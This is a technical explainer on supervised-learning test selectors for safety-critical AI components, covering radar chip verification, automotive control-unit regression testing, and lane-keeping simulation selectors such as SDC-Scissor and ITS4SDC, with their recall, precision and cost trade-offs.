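# Using supervised learning to choose tests for safety-critical AI components

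## What a test selector does and when it saves effort

A test selector is a model that predicts, from the results of earlier tests, which remaining tests are worth running. Engineers use selectors when each test takes hours of computing or a specialist's time and most tests reveal nothing new. They developed the technique for testing ordinary software and chips, and now also use it for AI components that can injure people when they fail, such as a car's pedestrian detector or lane-keeping controller.

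Supervised learning fits a model to examples with known answers. In test selection, the examples are past tests, each described by a list of properties, and the answers are their recorded outcomes. The model then predicts the outcomes of tests that haven't been run. These predictions determine which tests are run and which are postponed or skipped, so a wrong prediction can leave a dangerous fault in place.

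### Why tests are expensive and failures rare

A test needs an input, a run of the component on that input, and a test oracle, which is the rule or person that decides whether the run passed. The run often takes the most resources. *Supervised Learning for Coverage-Directed Test Selection in Simulation-Based Verification* (Masamba, Eder and Blackmore, 2022) studies a radar signal processor that Infineon makes for driver-assistance systems. Simulating one test of that design takes two hours on average. Covering all the behaviour in the test plan takes about two million randomly generated tests, which occupy 1,000 simulator licences for six months.

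Running a test on a neural network that classifies images takes little effort, but checking the result takes much more, because a person has to supply the right answer for each image. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, treat the small budget for this expert labelling as the main difficulty in testing neural networks. In driving, it can be hard even to say what the right answer is. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. Its solution is to score every simulated run on a continuous safety scale and count runs below a threshold as failures.

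Retraining a learned component adds to the testing effort because earlier test results may no longer hold for the new version. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) write in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* that when developers replace one module in a system assembled from separately trained modules, they currently retest every task that depends on it.

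Most of this testing effort confirms things that already work. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) traces the vehicle safety problem to the rarity of dangerous events, combined with the enormous number of ways a traffic situation can vary, and points to the same pattern in medical diagnosis and aerospace. Rarity also makes the selector harder to train, because it needs failures to learn from. If one test in a thousand fails, collecting 100 failing examples by running tests at random takes around 100,000 runs. *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that existing prediction methods tend either to raise too many alarms or to miss dangerous events.

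### The selection loop

Engineers first describe each test with features, using only what they know before the test runs. For a driving simulation, these could be the car's speed, the curve of the road and the weather. The smallest distance between the car and a pedestrian during the run would predict a collision very well, but engineers can't use it as a feature because they learn it only by running the simulation.

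For software tests, useful features come from a test's history and from the latest code change. *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (2025) treats a code change as a document whose words are the modified files. The feature set in *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (2026) includes how often developers changed a file over various periods. It leaves out data on individual developers because works-council and privacy rules restrict such data.

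Engineers then train the model on each description paired with its recorded outcome. The trained model scores every test in a pool of unrun tests, and engineers run those that score above a cut-off. The others form the skipped set. The engineers add the new outcomes to the training data, retrain the model, and start the next round.

The loop has a built-in weakness because new outcomes come only from tests that the model scored highly. If the model wrongly gives low scores to scenes with cyclists at dusk, those tests do not run, so their results cannot correct the mistake. Engineers therefore need an audit, in which they also run some tests picked by a fixed rule, whatever their scores, to measure how often the selector is wrong.

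### Four purposes, four predictions

What the model should predict depends on why the engineers are testing. If they want to find failures, it should predict pass or fail. Zhang and colleagues define this aim as choosing, within a fixed labelling budget, the batch of inputs on which the component's accuracy is lowest. Because many wrong answers can share one cause, they also group the wrong answers by similarity and count the groups.

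After a change to the component, the interesting tests are those that passed before and fail now. How often a test has failed in the past is a decent guide to failures in general, but *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* points out that it cannot identify tests that newly fail. To predict those, the model needs information about the change as well as the test.

Engineers who want to reach untested behaviour list the behaviours that the tests should exercise, and the model is instead used to predict how much a test would add to the coverage of that list. A test that passes can still be worth running if it exercises a behaviour that no earlier test did. The value to be predicted changes as tests are run, because exercising the same behaviour again adds no coverage.

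To measure a failure rate, we estimate the expected loss, which is the average penalty for the component's errors over the inputs it will meet. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) writes it as r = E[L(f(X), Y)], where f(X) is the component's output, Y is the right answer and L is the penalty for the difference. If the penalty is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, r is the failure rate. The ideal scheme draws each test with a probability proportional to its true loss, then corrects the estimate for the uneven drawing. Without the correction, the estimate would be far too high, because tests picked as likely failures fail far more often than the pool they came from. *Active Testing* (2021) confirms in an experiment that a single draw under the ideal scheme would give the exact answer. Nobody knows the true losses in advance, so a model has to predict them.

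A method built for one of these purposes may do poorly at another, and sometimes even at its own. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 selection methods in 1,640 experimental settings. Methods that simply favour varied inputs estimated accuracy better than methods designed to estimate it.

### Missed failures and wasted runs

Take an invented pool of 10,000 tests, of which 100 would fail. A selector runs 2,000 of them. Sorting the pool by what the selector did and by how each test turns out gives what statisticians call a confusion matrix:

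| | Test runs | Test skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail | 95 failures found | 5 failures missed |
| Would pass | 1,905 wasted runs | 7,995 runs saved |

Failure recall is the share of all failing tests that the selector chooses to run, here 95 out of 100, or 95%. Precision is the share of selected tests that fail, here 95 out of 2,000, or just under 5%. Although this precision is low, 2,000 tests picked at random would have found only about 20 failures. Accuracy is not a useful measure when failures are this rare, because a selector that skipped every test would be right 99% of the time.

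Missing a failure is much more serious than wasting effort on one unnecessary test, because it can put a faulty component on the road. Nobody notices the mistake, since the test that would have exposed it never ran. The five missed tests may also be related. If they are the only five with a pedestrian crossing in heavy rain, the selector has missed a whole failure mode (a group of failures with a common cause or pattern) despite its 95% recall.

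Software engineers have a strict answer to this risk, called safe selection, which leaves out no test that could reveal a fault in the changed program. For ordinary code, analyzing the program's dependencies can guarantee this under stated conditions. Rothermel and Harrold (1996) argue in *Analyzing Regression Test Selection Techniques* that projects which need very reliable code should insist on safe selection regardless of cost. A selector trained on past results gives no such guarantee, so engineers have to measure its recall.

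### The break-even condition

A selector saves effort only if

tests avoided × cost per test > cost of training data + cost of training + cost of audits.

In *An Empirical Study of Regression Test Application Frequency*, Kim, Porter and Rothermel draw on an older cost model of this kind by Leung and White, in which the savings are the costs of the tests that are not run.

In the invented pool, the selector avoids 8,000 tests. Suppose the engineers run 3,000 extra tests to train it and 400 of the skipped tests as an audit, for a net saving of 4,600 tests. If each test takes two hours, that saves 9,200 hours of simulation, enough to justify a good deal of model building. If each takes two seconds, it saves about two and a half hours, which does not justify a week of an engineer's time.

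Collecting training data is often the largest part of the effort a test selector requires, but it takes no extra effort when the data come from tests the project would have run anyway. Retraining the component makes some of this effort necessary again, because the selector's examples then describe an older version.

The inequality leaves out the cost of a missed failure. Microsoft's THEO, the selection strategy in *The Art of Testing Less without Sacrificing Quality* (2015), includes this cost by weighing saved test runs against the risk of shipping expensive bugs. That is reasonable for an office program. When a missed failure could injure someone, a monetary value is hard to defend, and it makes more sense to set the tolerable share of missed failures first and then save test runs within that limit.

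### Regression tests for a car's control unit

*Improving System Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Systems using Machine Learning Optimization Techniques* (Alagöz, Hoiss and German, 2018) uses machine learning to choose tests for an electronic control unit from a German carmaker. The unit runs functions that protect passengers and other road users. To test it, testers connect it to a rig that feeds it simulated signals, and a full system test takes up to several weeks. They repeat the test after each modification to check that nothing else has broken, which is known as regression testing. Because they cannot see inside the unit, they cannot tell which tests a modification affects, so by default they rerun them all. Past failures are also a poor guide to which tests to run, because up to 80% of the failures that a regression test detects in the automotive industry have not occurred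 before.

Alagöz and colleagues distinguish two errors: selecting a test that would pass and skipping a test that would fail. Their selector must skip no more than 1% of failing tests (a failure recall of at least 99%), and within that limit it minimises the share of passing tests that run.

The selector learns during the test cycle. It groups tests that have the same record of passes and failures in earlier cycles, then divides each group by features such as the function under test and the number of control units involved. Within each subgroup, it computes the share of executed tests that have failed so far. These shares correlate across groups because all the tests run on the same unit. The selector uses a weighted sum of them to estimate how likely an unrun test is to fail. It skips no tests until the estimates meet a 99% confidence requirement.

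For each test it skips, the selector adds the estimated chance that the test would have failed to a running total. This total may not exceed 1% of all failures, found and missed. It can reach 1 after 99 detected failures, but only about 0.1 after ten. The selector therefore has little room to skip tests on a nearly fault-free unit, even when skipping them would be sensible.

When each of the selector's decisions was final, about 74% of the passing tests still ran. Alagöz and colleagues reduced this to about 23% by letting the selector revise its decisions. Before running a newly selected test, the selector compares it with the riskiest test it has skipped and runs whichever carries more risk. Running a risky test it had skipped removes that test's risk from the total, which leaves room in the allowance to skip several safer ones.

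All the repeated runs met the limit on missed failures. Alagöz and colleagues accept either a miss rate of at most 1% or at most one missed failure, so a run can meet the limit with a miss rate above 1%. In a cycle with 20 failing tests, for example, one missed failure is a miss rate of 5%.

They also tried an ordinary linear classifier and a deep neural network on the same task, but both had zero recall, even on their training data. Failures were few and scattered among the passes, so a model that minimises its average error can do well by predicting a pass every time. The comparison is weak, though, because either model might have worked with standard remedies such as giving failures extra weight in training or lowering the cut-off for predicting a failure.

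Much of the scheme's safety comes from using the selector before a final regression test to full release standards. The selector only postpones tests, so a failure it misses in an early cycle may still be caught later. Once one test has failed, the carmaker cannot release that version of the unit anyway, so the remaining time is better spent on tests likely to expose further faults.

### Choosing simulations for a radar chip

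Masamba and colleagues aimed instead to reach untested behaviour in the Infineon radar processor. The test plan lists about 6,000 coverage points in almost 200 groups. Each point is a combination of conditions that some test should exercise. Because simulating a random test takes much more compute than generating one, their method, coverage-directed test selection, generates many tests and simulates only the promising ones.

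Supervised learning needs positive examples, and a coverage point that no test has reached has none. Masamba and colleagues therefore learn from groups of coverage points. For each group that still has unreached points, they use the tests that reached any point in the group as positive examples and an equal number of random tests that reached none as negative examples. A classifier learns to tell the two apart from the 300 configuration fields that define a test. The method assumes that tests reaching some points in a group resemble the tests that would reach the rest.

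Random testing runs first until it has covered 90% of the points, which takes roughly 5,000 tests. Each later round trains one classifier per unfinished group and simulates each classifier's top-ranked test. To avoid months of simulation, Masamba and colleagues simulated 86,000 tests once, stored the results and ran the selection on them.

*Hybrid Intelligent Testing in Simulation-Based Verification* (Masamba, Eder and Blackmore, 2022), a follow-up on the same chip, adds a method that needs no coverage labels. It ranks tests by how much they differ from those already simulated. The table gives the number of tests each approach needed to reach a given level of coverage.

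| Method | 95% coverage | 98% coverage | 99% coverage | Saving at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 12,866 | 29,300 | 44,200 | |
| Logistic regression | 10,420 | 27,282 | 42,667 | 3.5% |
| Decision tree (follow-up) | 11,770 | 27,179 | 41,458 | 6.2% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 10,911 | 25,801 | 39,419 | 10.8% |
| Neural network | 10,065 | 24,786 | 37,919 | 14.2% |
| Naive Bayes | 9,614 | 22,731 | 35,960 | 18.6% |
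| Novelty ranking, no labels (follow-up) | 9,049 | 22,132 | 37,227 | 15.8% |
| Decision tree, then novelty (follow-up) | 9,914 | 21,848 | 36,223 | 18.0% |

Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each field as separate evidence, performed best, at 99%. It saved 8,240 tests, or about 16,000 hours of simulation, and its training data came from tests that the project needed anyway. But the novelty ranking beat most of the trained classifiers without any information about coverage, so any selector that needs labels should have to beat a baseline like it.

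Even careful researchers can get the break-even calculation wrong. Masamba and colleagues compare the neural network with a decision tree. The network needed 4,415 fewer tests, but its experiment took five days and the tree's took one. Assuming a capacity of 1,000 tests a day, they calculate that the network saves nine days of simulation, for a net gain of five. At that rate, 4,415 tests take 4.4 days, so the net gain is less than half a day. The network is still well ahead in simulator time, saving about 8,800 hours for four more days of computing. How much it helps therefore depends on whether the project is short of simulator licences or calendar time.

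Masamba and colleagues also project the result onto full production and expect 1.7 million tests instead of two million. This is optimistic because the stored pool held 3,000 tests already known to achieve full coverage together, and so was much richer in useful tests than a randomly generated pool would be. Beyond 99% coverage, selection did not do significantly better than random testing, and engineers had to cover the last 60 or so points. Coverage is also only a proxy for finding bugs, which can occur in behaviour that nobody put on the list.

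Industry has been slow to adopt such methods. *Review of Machine Learning for Micro-Electronic Design Verification* (Bennett and Eder, 2025) cites estimates that verification takes up to 70% of a chip project's development time, yet after two decades of research, engineers still rely mainly on random simulation guided by experts. This is partly because the published techniques are hard to compare. *The Integration of Machine Learning into Automated Test Generation* (Fontes and Gay, 2022) reports a similar problem in software testing, where the 124 papers it surveyed rarely justified their choice of learning method or compared it with alternatives.

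### When the part under test is itself a learned model

The car's control unit and the radar chip are conventional engineered products, but when developers retrain a neural network, no edited line of code shows where its behaviour has changed, and the change may affect any input. Qin and colleagues conclude that analysing dependencies cannot make selection safe in this case, so safety has to be measured empirically. They measure it by the share of regressions that the selector lets through and the share of harmless updates that it flags.

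A negative flip is an input that the old version of a classifier got right and the new version gets wrong. Flips can occur even when overall accuracy rises, so developers still need to retest after an update that improves the average. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that flips are most likely when an update adds new classes. Changes to the test software can also alter results. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), a revision of the evaluation code changed which tests an unchanged model got right. A selector trained on results from different versions of the test software learns partly about that software, so engineers who store outcomes for training should also store the versions of the model and the test software.

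Qin and colleagues tested selection on simulated robot arms whose skills come from separately trained modules for reaching, grasping, lifting and placing. Their low-effort test runs a new module alone and records how often it succeeds. The high-effort test runs the whole chain of modules. A combined selector relies on the low-effort test and runs the high-effort one only when the first result is borderline.

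Over 48 module updates on a task with two arms, the combined selector matched the reference verdict in 81.25% of cases with half the testing effort of full retesting. Full retesting matched it in 75%, partly because it allowed small drops in success, while the reference counted anything short of an improvement as a regression. The difference is only three decisions, which is weak evidence that the selector beats full retesting, but the result does suggest that half the demanding tests added little.

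Qin and colleagues measured how differently the module versions behaved on recorded data, which takes less effort than running them on the task. These measures failed to identify the best version, which succeeded 88% of the time on its own, while the others succeeded 32% of the time at most. Including that version could shift the success rate of the whole chain by 52 percentage points.

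## Predicting which driving simulations will fail

A lane-keeping controller steers a car to keep it in its lane. Researchers have built many selectors for simulated tests of this controller because each test is simple to describe. The test is a road, and the test fails if the car leaves the lane. Testers know the road's shape before the run, so they can use it to predict the result.

### From road points to features

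Much of this work starts from SDC-Scissor, a tool that Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2022) introduced. Each of their tests defines a road as a list of points on a flat map. The simulator, BeamNG.tech, lays a road along a smooth curve through the points and puts a car at one end. The car must reach the other end without driving off the road or into the opposite lane. A program called Frenetic generates the roads with a genetic algorithm, which varies and combines earlier roads to find ones that are hard to drive. Failures are therefore much more common in these tests than in ordinary driving.

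SDC-Scissor reduces each road to 16 numbers. Six are the road's length, the straight-line distance from start to finish, the numbers of left turns, right turns and straight stretches, and the total angle turned. The other ten are the minimum, maximum, mean, median and spread of the turn angles and of the turn radii.

Basic physics suggests which of these should matter. On a flat road, the highest speed at which a car can take a bend without sliding is

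v = √(μ × r × g),

where μ is the friction between tyre and road, r is the radius of the bend and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With μ at 0.8, the limit is about 64 km/h for a radius of 40 metres and 32 km/h for a radius of 10 metres. The tightest radius on the road was in fact the most informative of the 16 features, and road length came only eighth.

Birchler and colleagues labelled each test by running it and recording whether it passed. Between 1% and 5% of the tests gave inconsistent results, depending on how they defined a failure, and they discarded these tests. The discarded tests are probably borderline cases that are hardest for a selector to predict, so leaving them out may make the results look slightly better than they should.

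### How well simple classifiers predict failures

Birchler and colleagues compared four standard classifiers. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no checks to the features, and a random forest combines the predictions of many trees. The fourth classifier was naive Bayes, which also did well on the radar chip. They trained the classifiers on 80% of the data, duplicating examples of the rarer outcome until passes and failures were equally common. They tested on the remaining 20%, leaving its proportions of passes and failures unchanged.

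They used two drivers. They ran BeamNG.tech's own driver, which has an adjustable risk level, in cautious, moderate and reckless modes. The other, Driver.AI, calculates the speed for each bend from the formula above. The table gives the results for logistic regression, one of the two most reliable classifiers. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Driver | Tests | Share that fail | Precision | Failure recall | Share of tests run |
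|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's driver, cautious | 1,178 | 26% | 43% | 87% | 53% |
| Simulator's driver, moderate | 5,638 | 45% | 65% | 78% | 54% |
| Simulator's driver, reckless | 1,729 | 96% | 99.6% | 83% | 80% |
| Driver.AI | 5,630 | 19% | 23% | 57% | 46% |

The moderate row differs from the published table, which lists a precision of 78% and a recall of 65% for failing tests. Those figures are consistent only if 55% of the tests fail, but 55% is the share that pass. The published table therefore seems to swap the columns for passing and failing tests for this driver. Swapping them back also makes the row agree with the overall result Birchler and colleagues report, a precision of 65% and a recall of 80%.

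A random choice of half the tests finds about half the failures, so the last two columns show how much the selector improves on random choice. For the cautious driver, it finds 87% of the failures with 53% of the tests. For the reckless driver, it offers almost no improvement despite near-perfect precision, because nearly every test fails anyway. Accuracy is just as misleading for the reckless driver. The first version of the work, a 2021 preprint by Khatiri, Birchler and colleagues, reported an accuracy of up to 93.4%, while the later version gives 70%.

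Driver.AI's failures were the hardest to predict. Birchler and colleagues attribute this to the small share of failures in its data, but the cautious driver's failures were almost as rare and the selector found most of them. Another possible reason is that Driver.AI already slows down for tight bends, which makes the bends less useful for predicting where it will fail.

### Savings against two baselines

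The share of failing tests in a pool affects precision much more than recall. In one experiment, Birchler and colleagues drew tests at random from a pool, ran only those that logistic regression predicted would fail, and stopped after running ten tests. They repeated this 30 times. When about 5% of the pool would fail, the 300 selected tests included 40 failures, a precision of 13%. The model skipped ten failing tests, so its recall was 80%. When 70% of the pool would fail, precision rose to 88%, but recall only to 85%. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of failing tests in the pool.

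The selector was most useful where failures were rare. It found 133% more failures than random choice in the pool with few failures, but only 30% more in the pool with many. Birchler and colleagues also found that, in the pool with few failures, the selector needed an average of 98.5 tests to find ten failures, while random choice needed 171. This cut the simulation time spent on passing tests from 8,079 to 4,664 seconds.

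A second baseline runs the longest roads first, because a long road gives the car more chances to go wrong. On a newer set of tests, 60% of the tests chosen this way failed, compared with 80% for logistic regression and 43% for random choice. The comparison appears to rest on ten selected tests, so logistic regression's advantage over choosing long roads is two failures. Naive Bayes and a decision tree did worse than random choice.

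### Training once or retraining during the campaign

Engineers can train a selector once on old results or keep retraining it as new results arrive. Birchler and colleagues compared the two approaches in six-hour campaigns in which a generator kept producing roads and the selector decided which ones to simulate. Afterwards they ran the skipped tests, which let them measure recall directly. The number of failures among the skipped tests is calculated from their figures.

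| Approach | Tests run | Failures found | Tests skipped | Failures among skipped tests | Failure recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selector | 472 | 195 | 0 | 0 | |
| Trained once | 405 | 265 | 309 | about 58 | 82% |
| Retrained during the campaign | 378 | 256 | 588 | about 177 | 59% |

The retrained selector started with 60 random tests, while the other had a stored set of 5,643, of which 3,559 were valid. But the two found almost the same number of failures. The retrained selector skipped three times as many failing roads, which hardly mattered because the generator could always supply another road. With a fixed suite, such as a list of roads that every new version must pass, a recall of 59% would be poor because the selector would miss 41% of the failures.

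Retraining may have lowered recall, because after the first 60 tests the selector learned only from roads it had predicted would fail. The small starting set could also explain the difference, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

Preparing the training data took far more time than training the model. Fitting logistic regression took less than a second, but simulating 3,559 tests took about 12 hours, and programming the road features took a week. At about 12 seconds per test, the selector would have to skip roughly 11,600 tests to make up for the 40-hour week of programming alone.

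### A selector trained on one driver does worse on another

Birchler and colleagues ran the moderate driver and Driver.AI on the same roads, trained classifiers on one driver's results and tested them on the other's. Classifiers trained on the moderate driver predicted its results with an average accuracy of 67.9%. Those trained on Driver.AI predicted the moderate driver's results with only about 41% accuracy on average, worse than random guessing.

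In the other direction, accuracy on Driver.AI's results fell only from 49.1% to 47.8%. Classifiers trained on Driver.AI's own results were already no better than a coin toss, so the small drop is not evidence that the knowledge transferred. Training on both drivers' results together gave 55.5% accuracy, higher than the separate result for Driver.AI but lower than the one for the moderate driver.

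Whether a road is dangerous therefore depends on the driver being tested. A driver that cuts corners and one that brakes early fail on different roads, even though the road features are the same for both. A new driver needs new labels and a new check of the selector. A new version of the same driver may too, but Birchler and colleagues could not test this because neither driver had an earlier version. They describe SDC-Scissor as a tool for regression testing but did not test it on an actual change to a driver.

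### Reading the road in order

Summary features such as a road's tightest radius leave out the order of the bends. A sharp bend just after the start is often harmless because the car has not yet picked up speed, while a gentler bend after a long straight can send the same car off the road. *An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars* (Güllü, Shah and Pfahl, 2025) describes both cases and reports no clear difference between the summary features of passing and failing roads in its 10,000 tests.

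Their selector, ITS4SDC, therefore takes each road as a sequence of 196 short segments connecting 197 points. The input for each segment is its length and its change of direction from the previous segment. The first change is set to zero, so rotating the whole road on the map doesn't change the prediction.

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, processes these pairs one at a time while keeping a memory of the earlier ones. ITS4SDC uses a bidirectional LSTM, which also processes the road from the end to the start, because the driver slows down for bends that are still ahead. The network has 220 memory cells and outputs a number between 0 and 1. If the number is above 0.5, the selector predicts a pass.

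Güllü and colleagues treat a pass as the positive result, so their published recall is the share of passing roads that the selector recognises. The failure recall, or the share of failing roads it recognises, can be calculated from their published figures. Their main dataset has 6,147 passes and 3,853 failures. A recall of 0.90 means that the selector recognised about 5,530 passes. With a precision of 0.88, it must have predicted about 6,290 passes, so about 750 of those were failures. It therefore found about 3,100 of the 3,853 failures, or 80%. The table applies the same arithmetic to their other results, which use a second dataset of 3,559 tests.

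| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Published recall (passes) | Failure recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tests | Same dataset | 87% | 90% | 80% |
| 3,559 tests | Same dataset | 63% | 77% | 40% |
| 10,000 tests | 3,559 tests | 63% | 67% | 54% |
| 3,559 tests | 10,000 tests | 64% | 85% | 30% |

The third row is the most worrying for anyone who wants to use a ready-made selector. Both datasets came from the same road generator, simulator and driver settings, yet failure recall dropped from 80% to 54%. The smaller size of the second dataset, which Güllü and colleagues point to, does not explain why a model trained on the larger one did badly on it. Despite the shared settings, the datasets must differ in something besides size.

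The choice of positive class also changes the comparison with SDC-Scissor. On the smaller dataset, logistic regression with SDC-Scissor's features had a published recall of 0.90 for passes, against 0.77 for ITS4SDC. Güllü and colleagues list their lower recall as a limitation. But logistic regression recognised so many passes because it predicted a pass for almost every road, and it found only about 15% of the failures. ITS4SDC found 40%, so it was better at predicting failures, which is what matters here.

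### The 2025 competition

The developers of each of these selectors were the first to test it. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) describes an independent comparison, a contest at the 2025 International Conference on Software Testing, Verification and Validation (ICST). The organisers used SensoDat, a collection of 32,580 lane-keeping tests with stored results. It contains 36 test suites, each with one road generator, one driver setting and one definition of failure.

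For each suite, the organisers gave five tools 80% of the tests to prepare with and asked them to select from the other 20%. The baseline selected each test with a probability of one half.

DETOUR took an average of 62 seconds to prepare. The other tools took less than a second, and ITS4SDC took about as long as the random baseline, which learns nothing. DRVN's developers had trained its model before the contest, and the timing suggests that ITS4SDC's developers had done the same. The contest therefore tested how well some pretrained models worked on new suites more than how well the tools learned from each suite.

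The organisers measured how many tests each tool selected, the share of those that failed, the simulation time per failure, the tool's running time and the curvature of the selected roads. They did not report failure recall, so the published results do not show how many failures each tool missed.

The "failures found" and "failure recall" columns are rough estimates calculated from averages, not published results. A suite has 905 tests on average, so an evaluation set has about 181. Of the tests that the random baseline selected, 38% failed, which implies about 69 failures in each set. Multiplying a tool's average number of selected tests by its average precision gives roughly how many failures it found.

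| Selector | Tests selected | Precision | Failures found | Failure recall | Simulation time per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITS4SDC | 68 | 0.80 | 55 | 80% | 65 s |
| Graph Selector | 72 | 0.54 | 39 | 56% | 116 s |
| Random choice | 88 | 0.38 | 33 | 49% | 156 s |
| DETOUR | 68 | 0.47 | 32 | 46% | 124 s |
| CertiFail | 48 | 0.52 | 25 | 36% | 129 s |
| DRVN | 14 | 0.74 | 10 | 15% | 73 s |

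The estimate could be several points off for any tool, because the suites range from 47 to 973 tests and a product of two averages is not the same as the average of the products. That error is too small to explain the gap between ITS4SDC and DRVN. Their precision is similar, at 0.80 and 0.74, but ITS4SDC found about four-fifths of the failures, while DRVN missed about 59 of the 69.

DRVN's recall is low partly because Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) designed it to choose a varied set of roads, using an image-recognition network to pick out likely failures (*DRVN at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition*). A small, varied selection could suit a team that can run only 14 simulations, but not one that wants to never run the rest.

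The contest did not settle whether DRVN's roads were more varied. The organisers compared the average curvature of the roads each tool selected and found no clear difference. An average does not measure variety, because ten identical roads can have the same average curvature as ten very different ones. The organisers also counted every failing test as a separate fault, so 55 failures could all come from the same weakness on sharp bends.

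ITS4SDC is still the best-supported selector of the five. Running every test in an evaluation set would take about three hours at the random baseline's average time per test, while running only the tests ITS4SDC selects would take about one hour but miss about 14 failures per set. That may be acceptable for a quick check during development if the skipped tests run later, but it is far from the 99% recall that the German carmaker required for its control unit.

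### From selecting tests to ordering them

In 2026 the contest's task changed from choosing a subset of tests to putting tests in order, according to researchr's *Competition Overview*, the official call for entries. Teams could enter at ICST or at a workshop on search-based and fuzz testing (SBFT), and each had its own ranking. Aryan, Starace and colleagues (2026) report on the ICST competition in *ICST Tool Competition 2026*, and Aryan, Fulcini and colleagues (2026) report on the SBFT one in *SBFT Tool Competition 2026*.

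The SBFT contest drew a single tool, which the organisers compared with random ordering. *SBFT Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition, which also drew only one tool. *ITEP4SDC at the SBFT 2026 Tool Competition* (Gullu, Shah and Pfahl, 2026) presents a new tool that the team behind ITS4SDC built for the 2026 workshop. The tool uses each road's curvature, angles and lengths to predict how likely the car is to fail on it, and puts the riskiest roads first.

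If the team eventually runs the whole list, ordering the tests only delays some of them. But if the team stops when its time runs out, it skips the remaining tests and again needs to know how many of them would fail.

### Which features make the outcome predictable

Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles*, looked for the features that separate passing from failing tests in SensoDat. They described each of 6,122 tests, half of them failures, with 19 road features and 181 features of the car's behaviour during the run, such as steering and stability-control activity.

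Their method, instance space analysis, places every test on a two-dimensional map so that similar tests lie close together and failures separate from passes. They first kept the 16 features with at least a moderate correlation with the outcome. After grouping features that carried similar information, they tried combinations with one feature from each group and kept the ten features that best predicted the outcome. To draw the map, they looked for the coordinates Z that minimise

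‖F − BZ‖² + ‖Y − CZ‖², with Z = AF.

F holds the features of all the tests and Y holds their outcomes. The matrix A turns features into map coordinates, while B and C turn the coordinates back into estimates of the features and outcomes. The first term is small when the map preserves the features, and the second is small when a test's position predicts its outcome.

Five of the ten features describe the road: its length, the largest and smallest turn angles, the spread of the angles, and the total area between the curves and the straight lines joining their ends. The other five describe the run: three measures of steering, the variation in stability-control activity, and the car's greatest height, which increases slightly when the body rolls in a fast turn. Together, these features suggest that the car tends to fail where a long straight leads into a sharp bend, and that it copes with a continuous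 curve or a series of bends that keep its speed down. This supports treating the road as an ordered sequence.

Road length was the strongest single feature, with a correlation of −0.71, so shorter roads failed more often. SDC-Scissor's second baseline was based on the opposite assumption, and it did better than random choice by picking the longest roads. A rule based on length can therefore help on one set of roads and hurt on another. Anyone who uses length as a feature should measure it on the planned road, because a simulation stops when the car leaves the lane, and the distance driven would reveal whether the test failed.

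Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues then trained classifiers on these features. A random forest did best when it had both the road features and the features of the car's behaviour, with a precision of 0.958 and a recall of 0.915. They suggest that such a model could choose tests without running them. It could then use only the road features, because the car's behaviour is known only after a run. With road features alone, the random forest had a precision of 0.911 and a recall of 0.869.

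Those results are still much better than SDC-Scissor's. Birchler and colleagues had tried more than 700 combinations of settings without getting an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.60. They concluded that features available before a run limit how well a model can predict failures. With five features of the same kind, the random forest reached an F1 score of 0.889 on SensoDat, so the limit seems to come more from the earlier data than from road features in general.

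There are two reasons to expect worse performance in practice. First, half of the tests in this experiment failed. With the same error rates, precision would drop from 0.91 to about 0.35 if 5% of tests failed, and to about 0.09 if 1% failed. Second, Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues split the tests at random. Genetic algorithms produce groups of similar roads, so the training data may have included roads much like those in the test set. Holding out whole suites would be a harder and more realistic check.

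The number of failures in SensoDat is unclear. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues write that they included all the failing tests, which would mean about 3,061 failures, or 9% of the collection. In the competition, however, 38% of randomly chosen tests failed. The two teams may have defined failure differently or used different parts of the data, so the labels need checking before anyone compares selectors across the two studies.

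### What bare roads leave untested

All these tests take place on a flat road with no other cars, pedestrians, junctions or roundabouts. SDC-Scissor's tests are also always on a sunny day. The organisers of the 2025 contest hoped to add obstacles and weather in later years.

The simulator's driver also has an advantage over a real car, because it gets the shape of the road directly from the simulator. The contest is meant to encourage testing of cars that steer by camera, but this driver can't mistake a shadow for a lane marking or lose the lane in low sun. The selectors therefore learn to predict mostly failures of speed and steering. A camera-based controller would fail in other ways, and its selector would need features for lighting, road markings and weather.

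Even for failures of speed and steering, the results apply to only one car. Güllü and colleagues note that tyres, suspension and stability control change which roads cause a failure, and advise collecting training data on the vehicle that will be tested. They also did not study how their model responds to a more cautious or more reckless driver.

In the one industrial trial, Birchler and colleagues connected SDC-Scissor to equipment from AICAS, a company whose software runs in more than five million cars. Over about five months, they built a system that turns simulated drives into the signals that a car's control units exchange. It processes a test in about 15 milliseconds, whereas AICAS staff need one to two days to write signals for 10 to 15 tests by hand. This saves time preparing tests, but the trial did not test selection or measure how many tests AICAS could safely skip.

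Traffic would make prediction harder. On an empty road, the list of points determines almost everything the car will encounter. With pedestrians and other drivers present, the outcome also depends on timing and on how road users react to each other. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues expect many more interactions between features in such scenes, which they leave to future work. A failure recall of 80% on empty roads therefore can't be used to estimate how many pedestrian collisions the same kind of selector would miss.

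## Choosing which inputs to label for a neural network

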